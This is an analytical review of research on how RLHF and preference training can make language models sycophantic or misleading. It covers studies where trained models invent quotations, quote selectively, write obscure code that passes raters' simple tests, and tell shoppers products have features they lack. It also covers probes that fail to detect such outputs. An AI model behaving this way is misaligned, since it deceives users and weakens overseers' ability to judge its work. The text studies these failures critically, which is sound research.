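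Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for example when raters prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The gap can then have the opposite sign to the bias. The paper gives an example with four answers in which the bias $B$ is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. The gap is guaranteed to be positive only if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs.

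The direction of the bias also depends on the user's view in each prompt. Raters who favour whatever the user believes will reward a defence of a tax cut when the user supports it and an attack on it when the user opposes it. Balancing a dataset between political views would therefore not remove the bias.

### What optimisation did in experiments

Under the theory, training can either increase or reduce sycophancy, and the results from Anthropic's models were mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. When it had more answers to choose from, its choice was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. Sycophancy was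 already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Best-of-n selection with the same reward model gave less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth. A harder test used 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher than an available truthful one.

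Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions from a test set built by Sharma's team, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models, so larger models in this range did not favor agreement less often.

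They then applied best-of-n selection to answers from a different model. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, though this comparison covered only one pair of models.

The 30–40% figure is less secure than the sign test. The agreeing and correcting answers came from separate instructions, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may have preferred an encouraging style to a critical one. They did not control for length or sentiment, which can also sway raters. In addition, the user is not always wrong. In 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts listed in the appendix, the user suggests the correct answer. In another, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user guesses blue. If such prompts count towards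 the 30–40%, some of the measured preference for agreement is harmless.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a model judge to track how a bias towards agreement grew during training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with one that emphasised its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions averaged 0.3 points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

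By then the emphasised version was the more sycophantic one for all 20 values, so training steadily amplified the bias. The effect was small, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. For some of the 20 values chosen at random, the emphasised version was less sycophantic.

Results from later models show that current training does not inevitably produce sycophancy. Fourteen models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time on prompts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote to invite agreement. Adding a short profile of the user, without any further training, raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points.

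### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $k$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They ask for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, measured by KL divergence, that agrees no more often than the starting model did. Exactly one policy meets this condition, and its penalty is

$$k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

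where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every optimisation strength. It cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps the probability at 30%. The differences in reward among agreeing answers, and among corrections, stay as they were, so training can still improve the writing of both.

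The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it does not reduce the sycophancy a model already had. A model that started at 30% stays at 30%, and a developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

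The researchers did not train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection by subtracting a similar agreement signal from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

Penalizing agreement during training would require knowing which user beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would also punish a model for correctly telling users they are right. A developer who knew this for every prompt could tell the raters, which would help those who are fooled but not those who knowingly prefer agreement. The penalty also requires software that detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to be noisy. A model trained against such a detector could learn forms of agreement that it misses, such as mentioning only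 the facts that support the user's belief.

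## The experiment on whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people

Sharma and colleagues found that well-written defences of false beliefs can win raters over, but they had instructed a model to deceive when writing those defences. Lang and colleagues showed how ordinary training could produce deception, but they simulated the rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to study the whole process with real people. They trained language models with RLHF, without telling them to deceive anyone, and asked raters to judge answers from before and after training.

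The researchers were looking for what they call "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often, even though its developers didn't intend this. Most earlier experiments had studied intended sophistry, which researchers produce deliberately, for example by prompting a model to mislead people or by training it on bad behaviour. Sceptics could therefore reply that sophistry would never appear by itself.

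Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and other researchers cited it as evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported that the training code had cut off most of the text the models needed. Their objection concerns how the models came to mislead people and mostly does not affect the measurements of the raters' mistakes.

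### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages from a dataset called QuALITY. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the correct one and the wrong one that got the most votes from earlier readers. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which option was correct. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it.

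In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each problem comes with unit tests, which automatically run the program on a given input and compare its output with the correct one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues could check every human rating against these gold labels. Neither task is typical of what people ask a chatbot, but both let the researchers count how often a rater is wrong.

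The researchers used three different rewards, two for the passages and one for programming:

- The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages, which Khan and colleagues (2024) had collected for an experiment on debate.
- The general reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.
- Programming had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

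The programming rule imitated raters' judgements well, with a correlation of 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). Passing the full set of tests correlated less strongly with raters' judgements (0.49), so even before any training, raters' approval followed success on simple cases more closely than it followed correctness.

Wen and colleagues started with two models of 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. They used Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of its task and then trained it on the rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

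### Raters with three minutes or ten

Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the answers about passages. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with experience in Python judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, but after a trial round they dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than ordinary annotators.

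Raters could see the whole passage but had three minutes to decide. Reading its 3,700 words at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. Raters judging programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, and "unsure" counted as rejection. Raters earned more for correct verdicts ($3 rather than $1.50 in the passage task). They did not know which model had produced an answer and never judged the same question twice.

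Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could rise without the model becoming any more persuasive, because training might correct the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which raters are more likely to accept.

### Approval rose without correctness

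Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three set-ups and raters made more mistakes.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Rater error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

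For the Chatbot Arena reward, Wen and colleagues also give the exact change in correctness, a fall of 1.8 points. That is enough to work out where the extra approval went. Let $f$ be the share of all answers that were wrong but approved, and $m$ the share that were right but rejected. Rater error is $f + m$, and approval minus correctness is $f - m$. Adding the changes in these two quantities and halving the result gives

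$$\Delta f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(7.4 + (9.4 + 1.8)\right) = 9.3$$

The share of answers that were both right and approved rose by only 0.1 points, so wrong answers that raters approved account for the other 9.3 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If raters had simply become more generous, they would have approved more right answers too.

Raters weren't good at the passage task even before RLHF. They were wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

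The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. For each set-up, the researchers sampled 200 questions, about half of which both models got right and half of which both got wrong, so each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions. If each answer received one judgement, the margin of error on each rise is roughly 13 points either way. The rises of 18 and 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figures could be much smaller or larger.

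The increase was widespread, with error rates rising for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% in programming. The programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), which is unsurprising with ten raters. Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. In the passage task, they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the starting model's, and wrote slightly more tests.

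Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. More of them approved wrong answers about passages with 100% confidence, while the increase in wrong approvals on programming tasks was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They also warn against reading these figures as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged raters from choosing "unsure".

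A control experiment supports the idea that the reward was responsible. The researchers retrained the models, rewarding only answers that matched the gold label, and raters judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. Raters of the passage answers often chose "unsure", because this reward didn't favour better arguments. Evidently, reinforcement learning makes wrong answers persuasive only if the reward favours something that also persuades people.

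### What the raters fell for

Both versions of the passage model made up evidence, but raters often noticed that the starting model's evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, and both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a loose general argument. The trained model gave what looked like long quotations, with estimates that open access would add billions of dollars a year to national economies. The rater agreed with it and mentioned the "statistics in the article". Wen and colleagues class those statistics as invented. Even real ones would not have supported the answer, because national economies can gain without publishers having more money.

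The trained model also misled raters by quoting selectively. In one story, beings called the Belphins govern the Earth, and both models wrongly said that the Belphins were aliens, not robots. A rater noticed that the starting model's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model combined several fragments about coming from the stars, and the rater accepted them as sufficient evidence. Someone checking the quotations would find the words in the story, but would have to read further to learn that they were misleading.

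The trained model also contradicted itself less, which removed a clue that raters had been using to catch wrong answers. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the model's arguments kept to one side, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler.

RLHF also made the model's wrong programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the starting model's typically failed the first.

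In one problem, the program had to decide whether the numbers in part of a list could add up to zero. The starting model put its reasoning in a short function called `check`, where the rater could see the error. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper function. Its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

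However, a program that passes simple tests is sometimes a real improvement. In another of the paper's examples, the trained model's program passed the simple tests and 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed none of the official tests. The rater was wrong to be completely confident in the trained model's program, but it was better than the starting model's. The gold label can't record this partial progress because it requires a program to pass every test.

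Training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and raters also wrote easy tests, so a program that handles easy inputs will tend to pass both sets. This is enough to explain the result without Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write.

### A detector with nothing to detect

If raters can't spot misleading outputs, developers might look for signs of them inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had done this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

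Building the probe takes very little data. The researchers give the model two versions of a short exchange in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The difference between the resulting activations defines a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far its activations point that way. On sleeper agents, the probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random flawed program as more suspicious than a random sound one.)

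Wen and colleagues replaced this simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing on the model they had trained. They conclude that a method's success at detecting intended sophistry is a poor predictor of its success at detecting unintended sophistry.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the result does not show that the model hid anything from the probe. A sleeper agent is trained to keep two kinds of behaviour separate and switch between them on a trigger, so its activations probably differ when the trigger is present. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't solve the problem may be in much the same internal state as when it writes a correct one. A probe for deception would then have nothing to detect, even though the output misleads people. Detecting such errors would require recognising wrong answers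 directly, which is close to solving the original task.

### What the models could not read

Chandna and colleagues first wanted to build on the experiment with AI feedback instead of human feedback. They reran the published code for the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward and found a similar pattern, in which the learned reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human ratings.

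Oddly, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The fine-tuned starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time however its arguments change, so correctness staying flat in this set-up is much less informative.

A possible reason is that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a much stronger model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. Its judgements are imperfect, but with the full passages it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions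 correctly.

If only 12–14% of questions could be settled from the text and the model guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 56–57%. Careful reading could therefore have added at most about 6–7 points above chance. Clues in the wording of the options might have helped a little more. If the control experiment used the same shortened passages, those clues could explain why correctness rose there.

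The reward model had even less information. When it scored an answer during training, it received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the passage. Without that text, the reward model could not check whether a quotation was genuine or whether the facts supported the chosen option, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Two very different outputs could look the same to the reward model, as in the CUDA example, where a silent log could hide a failed installation.

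So the policy rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The best remaining strategy was to pick either option and defend it well. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing text a major bug by the standards of a commercial RLHF system, and point out that the paper mentions neither omission.

The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. It limited both the problem descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off about a third of the descriptions. The model may have written dense code to finish within the limit, and some of its complicated branching may have covered cases described in the text it could not see. But in the version of their critique posted on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety research, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised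 if these limits explained most of the programming result.

For programming, a more important objection seems to be that the training used no human labels. The reward was a fixed rule, chosen because it resembled raters' judgements. This is closer to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using too few tests, than to RLHF. The experiment shows that optimising for a few easy tests produces programs that fool people who write easy tests. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a reward model learns from people's ratings of code.

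### Running the experiment again with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then changed the passage experiment, again using the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't fit passages that long along with the rest of the text, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered, whereas in the original experiment it answered first and then defended its answer.

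Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%. Under these conditions, training on a reward model made the policy more truthful, because finding the right answer had become a good way to earn reward.

To see how much the missing text mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and again removed them from the reward model's input. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full text. But the original pattern did not return. The critics report no reward hacking, which they define here as learned reward rising while accuracy falls.

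This second result weakens the critics' explanation. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the text was also missing here and they found no hacking by their definition. Either the new model or the new prompts must have made the difference. The critics lacked the computing resources for the run that would show which one it was, since each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They argue that either answer would count against the original claim, because the effect would depend on one old model or on details of the prompt.

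The critics also define reward hacking narrowly. The term usually covers a learned reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance, too. Wen and colleagues reported nearly the same thing, since correctness fell by only 1.8 points in their study. The critics write that the learned reward increased during training in the conditions they plotted. The model trained on shortened passages may therefore have learned to write more persuasive arguments for its guesses, but only human raters could have shown whether it did.

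The new prompts also changed the reward. They included instructions for the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct, and described a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story. Invented quotations had helped fool Wen's raters, and an evaluator with such a checker would be harder to fool that way. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it means the successful run had both a better-informed evaluator and a policy that could read the story.

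The re-run covers one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, where they expect the same problem, or with the programming reward, and they acknowledge that their evidence is partial. They have shown that accuracy can improve greatly when the text is available, but they have not measured whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong became more or less convincing to people. A model could become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong, which a false positive rate would reveal but an accuracy figure could not.

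### The authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen's team says that the limits on the reward model were deliberate. A person with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates the supervision such a person would give. The team adds that it never prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive people, or rewarded them for doing so.

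The argument has some force. Reward models in real systems do learn from raters who haven't checked everything, and on hard enough tasks the evidence may be unavailable to everyone involved. A reward model that isn't given the passage is an extreme version of that situation.

It is more extreme than the raters in the experiment, though. They had the passage and three minutes, and before RLHF they rejected more than half of the wrong answers. Khan and colleagues set no time limit for the judges whose labels were used to train the task-specific reward model. According to Wen, those judges could not see the whole story. But Chandna and colleagues note that they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, a debate between two sides, neither of which the reward model had.

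Raters' limited time also can't explain why the policy received only a tenth of the passage. Wen's team reply that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do. That may well be true, but developers who cut inputs would not normally train a model on questions it has no way to answer and then treat its failure to improve as a finding about RLHF.

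The two sides also disagree about the word "unintended". The critics think the flaws place the experiment among those that induce misleading behaviour on purpose. Wen's team now describe their models as model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for systems that researchers give a flaw in order to study it, and say that intention is a matter of degree. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural. The paper does contrast itself with earlier research that used brittle rewards designed for hacking, and says it follows a "standard RLHF pipeline".

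Wen's team are right that nobody set out to make these models deceptive, but the fact that the behaviour was unintended doesn't mean it is typical. The paper's importance rested on its claim that ordinary training produces the behaviour, and evidence for that would have to come from training under ordinary conditions.

### Human error and its cause

The raters' mistakes are evidence even if the training code was flawed. People with the full passage or a working program in front of them accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the starting ones. Cutting the models' inputs may explain how the models came to write that way, but their outputs still fooled people who had good reason to look for errors.

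The passage results also show that arguments learned by training against a reward model can persuade people. The policy never interacted with the 35 raters, and its reward model could not check facts, yet its arguments worked on people who could check some of them. Reward hacking often produces output that people reject at a glance. Here the output misled the people who might have rejected it, so the model would have passed a test based on their verdicts, as the robot hand would have.

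The claim that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people is not established. In the two set-ups based on passages, the models could not read the passage, and the programming set-up used no human feedback in training. Other findings don't settle the question, partly because they measure different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that it received more top ratings afterward, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and selectively true statements became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. That supports the general concern, but the frequency of such language doesn't show how often people judge wrong answers to be correct (the false positive rate).

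*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a less closely related behaviour, in which models pretend to comply with harmful requests. It compared six public versions of models from two families, some fine-tuned only on examples and others also trained directly on preference labels. The versions without preference training faked compliance slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). With so few models, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

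Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They accept that this has happened in released products trained on users' ratings, and consider the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about training on annotators' labels, and they think its effects are probably inflated.

The strength of the incentive should depend on whether the model finds it easier to be right or to seem right. Llama 3.1 could often find the correct answer, and the reward model could often recognise it, when they had the full story, but neither could do so without it. Difficult work for real users may fall anywhere between these extremes, for example when a model can find the answer but its raters have no time to confirm it. Neither team tested that combination. Testing it would require a policy that can read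 the whole passage, a reward model trained on the verdicts of people who had three minutes with the passage, and new raters to see how many of the remaining errors they miss.

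## A shopping assistant rated before the purchase is tested

Wen's raters had the passage in front of them, so with more time they could have caught most of the mistakes. A shopper can't catch a chatbot's mistakes just by spending longer on the conversation. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which televisions have 8K resolution, gets a clear answer, buys one and rates the conversation. The customer finds out whether the answer was true only when the television arrives, so a rating given before then measures how satisfied the customer expects to be.

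For *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an artificial shop to study the effects of training on ratings like this. The title stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", their proposed remedy, in which raters see a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

### A simulated customer

Each scenario has three products of the same type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full list, but the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The list leaves some features unspecified, so sometimes the honest answer is that the chatbot doesn't know.

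The researchers call the benefit to the customer true utility and score it with a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

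Liang and colleagues call their training method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but all the feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. It read conversations with the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of these choices. People took part only in tests of the finished chatbots and in a check on the simulated customer.

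When the simulated customer gave feedback before learning the outcome, its ratings rose during training, but the true utility of its purchases fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Wen's team used, and DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels.

| Training method | Feedback given | Customer rating | True utility |
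|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of simulated customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution. The list didn't specify the resolution of a $1,010 television, but the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that this television had 8K and was the cheapest option, and the customer bought it.

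The rating scale made the problem worse. A score of 4 out of 5 meant that the chatbot "provided accurate and helpful information", but the customer could not judge accuracy before the purchase. Ratings also rose while utility fell in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

### Showing the outcome before the rating

Waiting for real customers to use what they bought is slow, and letting people make bad purchases to collect training data is hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues use a simulation instead. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model generates the outcome, and the customer gives feedback only afterward. With "partial hindsight", the customer learns a limited amount, such as whether the product meets the requirement, while "oracle hindsight" gives the customer the full information.

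The theory behind the method compares two averages. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, including the product's features, and $EU(s,z)$ the benefit to expect from what a customer in that state of mind will do. The value in foresight and the value in hindsight are

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

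where $b(z)$ is the customer's belief about the world and $P$ is the simulator's. The chatbot's words can change $b(z)$, but they can't change $P$ as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot can still earn a higher hindsight score by leading the customer to a better purchase, but not by making a bad purchase sound good.

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of having the required feature, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot convinces a customer that the chance is 90%, the customer expects a value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An accurate simulator estimates $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. A simulator that wrongly puts the chance at 60% estimates $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, whatever the chatbot says.

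An inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the outcome, as Liang and colleagues emphasise, but it can still do harm. In the example, 0.2 is better than the 0 for buying nothing, so training would favour steering customers towards a product that leaves them worse off on average. If the simulator consistently overrates some kinds of product, more training data will not remove the error.

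The researchers tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but a shop is easy to simulate because the outcome depends mostly on whether a product has a listed feature. The results of medical or career advice are much harder to predict. Liang and colleagues accept that simple simulations may not be enough when an outcome develops over several stages.

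Partial hindsight also misses some bad advice. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. A customer who buys the $950 model and later learns only that it has adjustable racks will be satisfied, so the feedback won't reflect the $180 overpayment.

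### Two hundred people in the shop

Liang and colleagues then had 200 online participants act as customers in ten of the scenarios. Half the participants dealt with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on feedback given before the outcome, and half with a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

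| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The averages and standard deviations imply that about half of the people who used the immediate-feedback chatbot bought an unsuitable product, compared with roughly a tenth of those who used the other. The first ratings did not reflect this difference, so a developer who compared the chatbots by asking customers at the end of the conversation would have judged them equally good.

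The tie means that these participants failed to penalise bad advice, but they didn't clearly reward it either, and training can amplify a behaviour only if it is rewarded. A separate check provides evidence that people would have rewarded it. Thirty people compared two shops' chatbots in each of ten training scenarios, and the majority made the same choice as the simulated customer in all ten. However, ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and a majority vote hides the disagreement that individual labels would contain. Training on real people's immediate ratings would probably have caused a similar decline, but nobody ran that experiment.

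The study also couldn't show that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse than it was before training, since no participant used the untrained version. The evidence for that comes from the simulated customers. Participants chose from a few set questions and received answers generated in advance, so the results depend on replies in ten scenarios, however many people read them. Participants were also spending imaginary money to meet someone else's requirement, whereas a real customer might check the manufacturer's specifications before spending $1,000.

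Both models were small by the standards of 2025. Larger models might mislead customers more skilfully, or might already be more inclined to report what the product list says. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 44% before training in the shop, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight. On this measure, immediate feedback did little damage outside the shop, and most of the difference between the two methods came from improvement with hindsight.

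### Claims that stopped following the facts

*Machine Bullshit* examined the same trained models, so its "RLHF" models also learned from a simulated customer. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

The researchers made three versions of the product list for each of 1,200 scenarios. The feature the customer wanted was listed as present in the cheapest product in one version, unspecified in another and absent in the third. A language model then classified the chatbot's statements about that feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said the feature was present.

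| What the list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. The paper argues that false assurance grew more when the truth was unknown. The difference is statistically significant but modest, as the odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and 16-fold for absent ones. More strikingly, the chatbot claimed a feature in two thirds of the cases where its own list showed that the product lacked it.

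The researchers measured the link between the truth and the chatbot's claims using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. The trained chatbot was still somewhat less likely to claim a feature when it was absent, so it was not completely indifferent to the truth.

Training could also have produced the same numbers by damaging the model's ability to read the list. The researchers therefore asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They report that these beliefs did not become less accurate. After training, however, the model often told customers that a feature was present even when it gave that a low probability. The researchers infer that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than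 confused about it.

They summarise this in a Bullshit Index, based on the correlation $r$ between the belief $p$ and the claim $y$, which is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Suppose a model believes with probability 0.9 that each of two products has a feature, and with probability 0.1 that each of two others does. If it claims the feature for the first pair only, the correlation between its beliefs and claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for the second pair only, the correlation is −1 and the index is still 0, because consistent lying also depends on the truth. If it claims the feature for one product from each pair, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

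The belief test makes simple confusion unlikely, but "indifference" should not be taken to imply a motive. The test measures belief by asking the same model a different question, and the paper acknowledges that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The question also allowed only yes or no, so the model could not answer "unknown" when the list didn't specify the feature. The safest reading is that the model could still find the answer when asked directly, but training had taught it to reassure customers regardless.

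The index is also undefined for a chatbot that claims every feature is present, because a correlation can't be calculated when the claims don't vary. In a separate comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the published correlations don't match the published index values. For example, a correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, but the paper lists 0.952. Moving the decimal point one place to the left in every correlation would make all six pairs match. The error doesn't affect the shop results.

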